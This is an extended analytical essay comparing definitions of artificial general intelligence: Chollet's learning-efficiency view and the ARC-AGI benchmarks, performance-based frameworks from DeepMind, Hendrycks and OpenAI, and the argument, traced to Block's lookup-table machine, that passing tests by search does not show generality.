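Chollet deliberately left computation out of the formula because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful thing for researchers to work on. He listed efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as terms one might add for particular purposes.

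Greenblatt's system wrote about 8,000 programs for a puzzle, but it ran them all on the same three or so examples, so the search added nothing to *E*. Oddly, the formula counts GPT-4o's knowledge and Greenblatt's prompt against the system, but not the search. Taken literally, the formula implies that even blind search would score high if it started from a few simple operations that nobody had chosen with ARC in mind.

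Knoop did not accept this conclusion in 2024. He and Chollet discussed a data centre large enough to beat ARC by generating over 100 million programs per puzzle, and when asked whether that would be AGI, Knoop said "Not quite." He argued that efficiency is a hallmark of intelligence, and that a person doing a puzzle sees a couple of possible solutions and checks them instead of testing millions. His position is reasonable, but it relies on one of the optional terms, so it goes beyond the 2019 definition.

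ARC Prize has since measured efficiency in two ways, which treat compute differently. Its *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost per task, so a system that needs a lot of computation looks worse. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how many actions a system takes. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it gets (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that this single number is meant to cover data, time, compute and risk.

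Counting actions doesn't really measure compute, because reasoning steps and tool calls don't count as actions. An agent that has written its own simulation of a game can try a million moves in the simulation, and only the moves it makes in the game count. A hybrid that searches heavily between moves therefore goes unpenalized, as it did under the original formula.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes action counts as the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the ARC series. For their first six years, the ARC benchmarks reported how many puzzles a system solved, even though they were based on a definition of intelligence as efficient learning.

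### Why this view welcomes hybrids

Chollet's recommendation of a hybrid goes back to the 2019 paper, which sketches a possible ARC solver. The solver would build candidate programs from a language of grid operations, reusing pieces that had worked on earlier puzzles. It would rank the candidates by simplicity or by how likely they seemed, using a ranking that could be learned, and then submit the answers from the top three.

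In the 2024 talk, Chollet argues that deep learning and program search have opposite weaknesses. A neural network needs many examples that cover the range of cases it will face, but once trained it makes quick, approximate judgements. Program search can find a rule from one or two examples, but there are far too many possible programs to try them all. He therefore proposes using a neural network's quick judgements to decide which programs are worth trying.

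He compares this to planning a journey on the Paris metro. The metro is a network of stations and connections, so finding a route is a search problem. But a map of the stations shows at a glance roughly which direction to go, which rules out most of the possible routes. Similarly, a chess player uses intuition to pick out a few lines of play, then calculates them.

Knoop says that the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of 100 every decade, and Chollet told Patel that program searches for ARC typically use 100 to 200 basic operations. With 100 operations, each extra step in a program multiplies the number of possible programs by 100, so a decade of cheaper computing lets the search cover programs one step longer. If a neural network can narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, the same saving allows almost three more steps, since 5 × 5 × 5 is 125. Guidance therefore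 helps more as programs get longer, provided it keeps the right operation among the five.

Chollet also said in that interview that giving a language model a code interpreter is perfectly legitimate, but that he would call training it on millions of ARC-like puzzles cheating. ARC Prize went further in its analysis of the 2025 results, writing that "refinement is intelligence", though it added that AGI still needed new ideas.

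Some evidence suggests that the two approaches complement each other. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program search with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which they report as better than either alone. But the two solvers contributed answers separately, as an ensemble, so the result doesn't show that a neural network can guide a search.

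A harness by the company Poetiq is closer to what Chollet had in mind, since it has a language model propose and refine its own solutions. Chollet and colleagues verified that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. They concluded that closing the remaining accuracy gap on these puzzles was mainly a matter of engineering, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas.

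That was in January 2026. Faisal reports that by December, four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source systems that run offline. The competition's hardware limits kept these systems from being expensive to run, so the efficiency gap, measured by cost, closed much faster than the forecast suggests. But the 2019 definition is about how much training data the systems needed, which is a different matter.

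Knoop and Chollet were also too pessimistic about commercial models. In October 2024 they said that no existing frontier approach could beat ARC, and Knoop expected the solution to come from an outsider instead of a company training massive models. OpenAI's o3 proved them wrong within two months. *ARC-AGI-3* now credits reasoning models with some genuine ability to handle new tasks, but says that language models without such reasoning still do poorly even on the first set of puzzles. It seems fair to read this both as support for Chollet's original point that a system has to adapt when it meets the task, and as a concession that the system didn't need the explicit program search he recommended.

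### Why a solved benchmark is still not AGI

ARC Prize's current definition of AGI requires a system to be able to learn anything people can learn, just as efficiently. A system isn't AGI if there is even one human skill that it can't learn, or can learn only with vastly more experience than a person needs. But no finite set of puzzles can show that a system could learn every skill people can learn, and a perfect score shows only that it can solve puzzles of that kind.

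In June 2024, before anyone had beaten the ARC benchmark, Chollet told Patel that a system that solved it after training only on core knowledge would not necessarily be AGI, though it would probably be a huge milestone on the way. He was less guarded when Patel asked whether a score of 80% would put us on track for AGI, replying, "Quite possibly, yes." These answers are compatible, since being on track for AGI does not mean having reached it, but it is easy to see how people came away with different impressions.

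Once a benchmark is public, developers know what kind of task to expect, so a system built for the benchmark no longer faces a kind of task its developer didn't foresee. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and its designers made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones. On its official leaderboard, ARC Prize tries to discount gains from preparing specifically for the benchmark.

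*ARC-AGI-3* supports this policy with an experiment. Researchers designed harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the full public set, which they had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game it scored 0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to new games. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because neither of these games is among the three that the researchers designed for, so the harness evidently did carry over to one of them. The experiment does show that the same model can fail completely or score almost perfectly depending on what the harness's designers happened to anticipate.

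The paper also argues that reasoning models fall short of AGI because they depend on knowledge. They do well where the underlying model knows the field and answers can be checked exactly, as in programming. The paper claims that human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge in this way, which seems overstated given Chollet's own remark that people can't reason without building blocks. It would be more defensible to say that people need much less knowledge of a field than these models do before they can start to reason about it.

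### The standard that moves

ARC Prize says its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. When systems master one version, it releases another. Critics can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy the benchmarks' designers, since *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". For example, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize's report on the result said that benchmarks must advance as AI does.

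Chollet had already discussed a general form of this complaint in 2019, that people often stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine acquires it. He blamed this on a mistaken assumption about the tests. Chess programs showed that a machine can play chess without general intelligence, which people had naturally assumed it would need because they use their own to learn the game. On his account, this changed people's opinion of chess as a test, but not their idea of intelligence.

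This reply would be too convenient if he had promised that ARC was different, but he claimed less than AGI for it, though still a good deal. He suggested that a human-level ARC solver would let people program a computer by showing it a few examples, across a wide range of tasks that normally require human-like fluid intelligence. He called these claims "highly speculative", compared them to earlier hopes that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive ability, and said they might fail if ARC turned out to have shortcuts. He also acknowledged that the puzzles might not be diverse enough and that nobody had established that scores on them predicted anything else.

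So the definition has stayed much the same since 2019, and Chollet never said that solving ARC would be AGI. The objection that the standard moved is stronger against the publicity. ARC Prize renamed the benchmark ARC-AGI and introduced the 2024 talk by calling ARC-AGI the only benchmark that measures progress to AGI. Knoop ended the talk by telling the audience that one of them might be able to "crack AGI". Anyone who took this at face value had good reason to feel that the standard had moved when systems reached 85% and ARC Prize announced the next version.

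This view also has a stopping rule. Chollet said in December 2024, in a passage that Chollet and colleagues quote, that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize (2025) adopted this as its working definition. The rule makes the changing benchmark much easier to defend, because each new version is an attempt to find another such task, and the attempts are supposed to fail eventually.

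But this rule isn't equivalent to the definition in terms of learning, because a system trained on every task that people find easy would leave no gap, even if it had learned each one very inefficiently. The rule also depends on how hard the designers look for a gap and on what they count as easy. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and a game could qualify if at least two completed it. A game that eight out of ten people fail to finish is not obviously easy for regular humans, although many of the games had six or more successful players. ARC Prize has not said how long designers would have to search without success before it declared the gap closed, so a sceptic can always ask for another version of the benchmark.

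### If compute is cheap

Patel also objected in the 2024 interview, asking what good intelligence is if brute force can score well on everything that supposedly requires it. A customer who wants a puzzle solved has little reason to care whether the system tried two programs or two million, as long as the price is low.

Chollet answered that brute force works only when the world stays the same. He told Patel that many insects get by on behaviour fixed in their genes, because their surroundings are predictable enough for evolution to have produced the right responses. People face situations that neither they nor their ancestors have met, so no amount of preparation could cover them all, and he thought this was why intelligence evolved.

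The answer is a good defence of efficiency with data, because a company can buy more processors but can't buy a thousand examples of an event that has happened once. It is a much weaker defence of efficiency with compute. A hybrid that sees three examples of a new rule, writes 8,000 programs and finds the right one has adapted to something new with very little data. If the computation costs a few cents and finishes in time, it is hard to see what is missing. The objection therefore succeeds against Knoop's argument about the data centre, as long as the search stays affordable, but it barely affects the 2019 formula.

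Compute also has to be cheap enough, and for blind search it will never stay cheap enough for long, because each extra step in the program cancels out a decade of falling compute prices. This is a reason to guide the search well, but it doesn't show that an expensive guided search is unintelligent.

Patel then asked whether it would still be memorisation if AI had replaced all remote workers and was producing trillions of dollars of output. Chollet said that it could be, since one can automate almost anything as long as the work doesn't change, and that automation is not the same as intelligence. His definition therefore allows for a machine that transforms the economy without being AGI. Some people will take this as a sign that he has defined the wrong thing. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, is milder. It accepts that learning new skills efficiently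 is clearly a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that everything covered by the broad, ordinary notion of intelligence comes down to this ability.

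## The view that general intelligence is broad competence, however it is produced

Under Chollet's definition, a machine could do nearly all of the world's paid work and still not be AGI. Most other definitions rule this out, because they depend only on what a system can do and how well. On this view, a hybrid is AGI if it performs well enough across a wide enough range of tasks, whether it reasons its way to an answer, recalls something similar from its training, or writes 8,000 programs and keeps the ones that fit.

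The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge can't, the machine passes, regardless of how it works.

Machines can now pass some versions of the game. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a March 2025 test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that the game is too weak a test of AGI, since in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. But like Turing, they ask what a machine can do instead of whether it thinks, because they believe this is much easier to measure and matters more for the machine's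 effects on the world.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues rate a system by its performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and its generality (how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard).

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
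| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

Morris and colleagues give a general system the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at a Competent level but was only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated it Emerging AGI overall. Their examples date from 2023, although the paper's September 2025 revision still lists them. They think Competent AGI best matches what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

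From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. This makes the standard for Competent AGI surprisingly high. An average accountant is at the 50th percentile of accountants, but would do far worse than the average lawyer at law and the average programmer at programming. If the list of tasks includes much professional work, no single person meets the standard for Competent AGI.

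No list of tasks for testing this kind of competence exists yet. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark, and they leave open which tasks one should include and what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are also inconsistent and still count as generally intelligent. They do say that the tasks should include learning new skills, since nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use, but they treat this ability as one requirement among many, while Chollet treats it as the whole of intelligence.

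A hybrid loses nothing under the framework by using program search, but it doesn't gain much either. Greenblatt's search made GPT-4o much better at one kind of puzzle, which would hardly affect a rating that depends on most cognitive tasks. A coding agent that writes and tests programs for many kinds of tasks could affect the rating more. Even then, testing helps only where running a program can show that an answer is wrong, as it can for a spreadsheet but not for a short story.

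Design does matter when part of the system is a person. Mechanical Turk can handle a very wide range of tasks, but Morris and colleagues place it at Level 0 because it passes them to human workers. They also say that the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rate as Expert, may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best results. Greenblatt spent six days on his prompts, so by the same reasoning his system's best score overstates what an ordinary user would get from it.

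One weakness of the framework is that generality has only two values, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism, according to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five grades of generality instead. Current systems may be excellent at a third of all cognitive tasks or at two thirds, and the two cases would look much the same in DeepMind's table.

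Google DeepMind has since started on the missing tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing efforts, including Chollet's, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes ten cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, including perception and attention. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google announced a public competition to build tests for these abilities.

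### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already produced a scored list of mental abilities. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To decide which abilities to include, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on which test results tend to go together. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory.

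The map gives them ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. A total of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
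| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer factual questions without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a sound or image | 3 | 3 |
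| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some accounts give GPT-5 a total of 58, but the scores in the table add up to 57. Those scores are very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other mental tasks, which is a reason to use puzzles as a shortcut for measuring general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't necessarily hold for AI, so they give reasoning the same weight as hearing or speed. Finding hidden rules is worth 4 points out of 100, and adapting when a rule changes without warning is worth 1. They describe both skills as related to ARC-AGI, so a hybrid that solved every version of it would get at most 5 points for doing so, and GPT-5 already had 2 of those.

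Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The rule-finding tests use Raven's matrices, puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes, and full marks require a score at or above the 90th percentile, so about nine people in ten would fall short of 100 on this part alone. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered every area, not just someone with a degree.

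### External aids

If only performance matters, it shouldn't matter whether a system remembers a fact or looks it up. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, at least for current systems. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another, and warn that this creates a brittle illusion of generality.

One of their examples is the very long context, which lets a developer put an entire codebase into the prompt so that the model appears to remember it. They object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Their other example is retrieval, in which the system searches a database or the internet and adds the results to the prompt. They think retrieval hides the model's unreliable access to its own knowledge and, more seriously, its lack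 of a memory that grows with experience. They would accept a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it learns.

Their test rules mostly follow from this. Evaluators have to turn off external tools when testing arithmetic, short-term memory of text, and whether the model makes things up. Memory tests take place in a new session so the model can't reread the original conversation. But the rules allow search for questions about current affairs, and the instructions for the rule-finding tests don't mention tools.

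These rules would count against many hybrids. The notes files that Frieder's agents keep look like the kind of aid Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, though it is debatable whether an agent's own notes are an external tool. Program search isn't one of their examples, but it fits the description too. GPT-4o was unlikely to find the right rule in any one attempt, and Greenblatt made up for this by using the model's ability to write thousands of programs.

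The objection to contortions such as long contexts and retrieval is compatible with the idea that design is irrelevant only if the trouble is that they fail on longer or harder tasks. In that case, a good enough test will reveal the failure and there is no need to ban anything. Hendrycks and colleagues have such tests, including one in which the AI has to recall a story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. If a system with a well-organised set of files passed all of them, someone who cares only about competence would have no reason to mark it down. It might still score zero under the ban on tools, so their definition is partly about how a system works.

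People also use tools. A reader commented on Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* that an expert is far more capable at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software, so a comparison with "human ability" depends on an arbitrary choice of equipment. Morris and colleagues treat which tools to allow the person as an open question whose answer may vary by task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would prefer to compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. By the same standard, it would be fair to compare a hybrid that has a Python interpreter with a programmer who also has one.

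### How the average changes the verdict

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this lets a system make up for a complete failure in one ability by excelling at others. He compares intelligence to a machine limited by its weakest part.

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean penalizes uneven scores. It is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. If a system scores 50% on each of two abilities, both means are 50%. If it scores 90% on one and 10% on the other, the arithmetic mean is still 50%, but the geometric mean is √(90 × 10), or 30%. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero.

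GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati reports 16%, because he replaces zeros with a very small number to keep the formula from collapsing. This choice has a large effect. Starting from the scores in the table above, which total 57, and changing only the one for memory storage gives:

| Score for memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
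| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.0001% | 57% | 15% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

It would be hard to design a test that could distinguish the first three rows, so we can learn little about GPT-5 from a geometric mean of 15% or 39%. The last row is more informative. Fourati considers the same improvement, from 0% to 30%, and finds that it raises his measures substantially. It adds only three points to the arithmetic mean but raises the geometric mean from roughly zero to more than 50%. If a harness with a notes file could produce such an improvement, the decision to count the harness as part of the system would matter more than anything else about GPT-5.

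Fourati prefers to average over a range of means, from the arithmetic mean to ones stricter than the geometric mean. This gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. In support, he notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence because the two scales are unrelated, so their percentages need not match. The winning ARC-AGI-2 system of 2026 scored over 91%, but that does not mean it has 91% of general intelligence.

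If AGI requires a score of 100%, the choice of mean affects how close a system seems to be to AGI but not whether it qualifies, because both means reach 100% only when every ability does. With a lower threshold, the choice can also affect whether a system qualifies. At a threshold of 90%, for example, a system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory would be AGI by the arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean would be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that their total score could mislead, and they recommend reporting all ten ability scores with it.

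### OpenAI's definition

The definition in OpenAI's charter covers systems that are highly autonomous and "outperform humans" at most of the work that has economic value. Like the other definitions, it sets no conditions on how the system works. It differs from them in requiring autonomy and in considering only economically valuable work.

Morris and colleagues like that economic value can be measured, but they point out that a system could be capable of valuable work that nobody uses it for, for legal or social reasons. They would count the ability alone. They also worry that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear economic value. OpenAI's charter doesn't say whether "work" includes physical labour, and they suspect that it doesn't, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

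"Outperform" is also a demanding standard, since matching the average professional wouldn't be enough. Morris and colleagues think the definition fits their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile, better than their Competent level. Todd reads it less strictly, to mean that an employer would prefer to hire an AI over a person for almost any job.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave economic value out of their definition and note that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. That is a good argument against defining AGI as $100 billion in profit, as OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once did. It is a weaker argument against OpenAI's charter, because an iPhone doesn't do most people's jobs. A collection of hybrids might do them if a company built one for each occupation, with its own harness and way of checking answers. That collection could satisfy the charter, which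 refers to "systems" in the plural, even if no hybrid in it could do more than one job.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models are generally intelligent. They start from a definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson, they require breadth, or ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance in each.

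They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is the ordinary conversation and basic literacy needed to pass the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

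Chen and colleagues spend much of the comment arguing that critics ask more of machines than of people. No individual knows everything or can do every job, and people also confidently misremember things. They also answer Chollet's view, or at least the complaint that language models need far more examples than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to become one is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true, but Chollet would reply that he is measuring how efficiently people learn, not how well they play, and the person who took one year would probably learn the next game faster.

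Greg Brockman's claim for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was vaguer. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he ended a briefing with those words but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) recast his remarks as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI.

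OpenAI's examples of what Astra can do suggest broad competence. It can lay out a circuit board, draft a tax return and build a 3D scene, and it helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. But a list of successes, even impressive ones, can't show that a system outperforms people at *most* valuable work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI.

### Why similar definitions give different answers

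Todd applies several definitions of this kind and finds that AI doesn't yet meet any of them. One comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who defines AGI as AI that can match people at almost every kind of mental task. Chen and colleagues start from a very similar definition but reach the opposite conclusion.

Part of the disagreement is about which humans to compare AI with. Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual, who is good at some things and hopeless at others. Todd, like Morris and colleagues, compares it with people skilled at the task, because employers don't hire at random. A model that writes better code and knows more law than most people easily passes the first comparison, but it may still fail the second if it is worse than the average programmer and lawyer.

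But this doesn't explain everything, because Todd also lists things at which AI was worse than almost anyone, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. So the more important question is whether a serious gap in one ordinary ability disqualifies a system that is strong nearly everywhere else.

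Memory is the clearest case. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a system without long-term storage has a form of amnesia, and they can't give it full marks however well it does otherwise. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, likens language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who can't form new memories, but says that such deficits don't mean someone isn't generally intelligent. Both positions seem reasonable, since they answer different questions. Someone with severe amnesia can be highly intelligent but probably couldn't hold down most jobs.

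The definitions also disagree about autonomy. OpenAI requires a great deal of it, while Chen and colleagues require none. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

| Definition | Compared with | Range required | Autonomy | Verdict |
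|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues (Competent AGI) | The median skilled adult at each task | Most cognitive tasks | Rated separately | Not yet reached |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | All ten abilities | Not stated | GPT-5 at 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Humans at work | Most economically valuable work | Required | Not met, according to Todd |
| Chen and colleagues | An individual human | Several areas, in depth | Not required | Met |

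Todd was discussing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of these verdicts is about Astra. Some of the gaps he listed may have closed since. For example, Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from experience, but not that it would remember them a month later.

Critics say that Chen and colleagues relax their own definition when it suits them. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that they start from the cognitive tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body, but then call it anthropocentric bias to require a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because "general intelligence" can come in degrees and have gaps, whereas most people who use the term "AGI" have a particular threshold in mind. One can accept that language models have a good deal of general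 intelligence and still deny that they are AGI.

Tim Maudlin's objection, on the same site, applies to every definition based only on performance. He imagines a lookup table large enough to contain a good response to anything anyone could type. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin thinks this is beside the point, since the example only has to show that the right outputs don't guarantee intelligence. The objection matters little to an employer who wants to know whether a hybrid can do a job, but much more to someone who takes a high score as evidence of what the system would do on an untested task.

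## The view that passing a test by search does not show generality

Nobody will ever build Maudlin's lookup table, but many people make a similar complaint about real systems that pass tests by searching. They accept the score and deny that it tells us anything about what the system could do elsewhere. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A benchmark presents all its tasks in one format.
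2. A person studies the format and designs a search to suit it, along with a verifier that rejects wrong candidates.
3. The system does well on the benchmark by running this search.
4. The person's general intelligence and the regularity of the format are enough to explain the score.
5. A task in another format would need another search, which a person would again have to design.
6. The score therefore gives no reason to expect the system to succeed at other tasks.

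On this view, a score achieved through search gives us no reason to think a system is general, though the system could still be general.

Premises 1 to 3 describe Greenblatt's 2024 system accurately. Every puzzle consisted of coloured grids with a few worked examples, and he designed the prompts, the revision step and the vote for that format. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4.

### Who did the thinking in 2024

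One commenter on the Redwood Research blog found it odd to credit GPT-4o with the intelligence instead of Greenblatt's "own cleverness in reshaping the problem". The commenter called the model a useful component but said it doesn't build systems. Another said Greenblatt was helping the model by using different prompts for different kinds of puzzle.

Greenblatt agreed that he deserved some of the credit, but pointed out that the method wouldn't work at all without GPT-4o or a similarly capable model. He thought his work on the prompts and grid descriptions was more like teaching the model and helping it to see. A child left in the woods and never taught anything would be a much worse programmer, he argued, so society deserves some credit for any programmer's ability. Similarly, someone who lost their sight would be much worse at ARC puzzles. He added that a system built around people can also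 remove most of the interesting intelligence from a task.

He thought all three applied, but the last one supports his critics. If a call-centre worker solves a customer's problem by reading from a script, most of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the script. So premise 4 depends on whether Greenblatt's prompts were more like an education or a script.

One reader answered that working with a language model can feel like teaching, but the model doesn't change and retains nothing from one conversation to the next. A pupil who learns a method can use it years later on a problem the teacher never thought of, whereas GPT-4o needed Greenblatt's worked examples in its prompt on every attempt. The reader granted that the model and the teaching material together form a larger system, which could be said to learn as people add more material. In that case people are doing at least part of the learning,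 which is roughly what premise 4 claims.

Other readers objected to the search itself. One said that generating 5,000 programs was "less 'reasoning' and more luck". Another asked whether Greenblatt would call a random program generator intelligent, since it would also find the right answer eventually. Greenblatt had already answered a similar objection, that the method was fancier brute force, by saying that sampling at random from all possible programs wouldn't work nearly this well. People consciously consider fewer candidates than GPT-4o, but he thought this was a difference in degree rather than in kind.

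A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a rule takes five steps, with 100 possible operations at each step. That makes 10 billion possible programs, so 8,000 random draws would have less than a one in a million chance of including the right one. GPT-4o found the right program for about half the puzzles. The comparison also favors random search, because it assumes that somebody has already chosen 100 operations that are useful for grids.

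One reader, who was undecided, imagined an AI that needed 10,000 attempts to solve an ARC puzzle and 10 million to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem in mathematics. Even if we granted that such a machine had a general ability to learn, he wrote, it wouldn't be general in the usual sense. But he also suspected that people dislike this approach only because brains can't run thousands of attempts in parallel, and that it would be foolish not to have a machine do so.

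### A choice between three claims

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt argued that his result forces people to give up at least one of three claims:

- Getting a modest score on ARC-AGI, such as 50%, requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Selecting from about 6,000 programs doesn't count as learning.
- Current language models never learn anything after training.

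He gave up the last one. Selecting from 6,000 programs works only if the model's guesses are already close to the right rule, and he thought GPT-4o could get that close only by learning something from the examples in its prompt.

Someone who accepts the numbered argument would probably give up the first claim instead. If the test's format is regular enough, a search can score 50% without doing anything that deserves to be called learning. Greenblatt recognised that this could happen through brute-force search over a special-purpose programming language, or through training on a huge number of similar puzzles, but he thought these concerns applied much less to his own method.

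He rejected premise 4 but accepted a weaker version of the conclusion. He wrote that a lot of work on getting the best out of a model could greatly improve its ARC score, but that the gains might not transfer to more important and realistic tasks. One of the improvements he listed but hadn't tried was to sort the puzzles into many more categories and build special prompts and tools for each, which he said would somewhat defeat the point of the benchmark. One can consistently think that the model did some of the thinking and that its score is still a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere.

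### Block's machine

The philosophical version of this argument is much older than language models. Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence.

Suppose the test lasts an hour, so that the number of conversations that can be typed is enormous but finite. Suppose also that a large, clever and well-funded team writes down every conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might imagine a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, and write what she would say.

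The machine stores all these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It gives a sensible reply to anything the judge types. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

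He uses this to defend what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every possible input even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour, looking it up, rules out intelligence. He doesn't think a system must work as people do to be intelligent. If we met Martians who talked and traded with us but whose minds worked differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He says that his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what that is.

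*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. If that is right, a good enough test of behaviour could show whether a machine is intelligent, which Block thinks we can learn only by looking inside.

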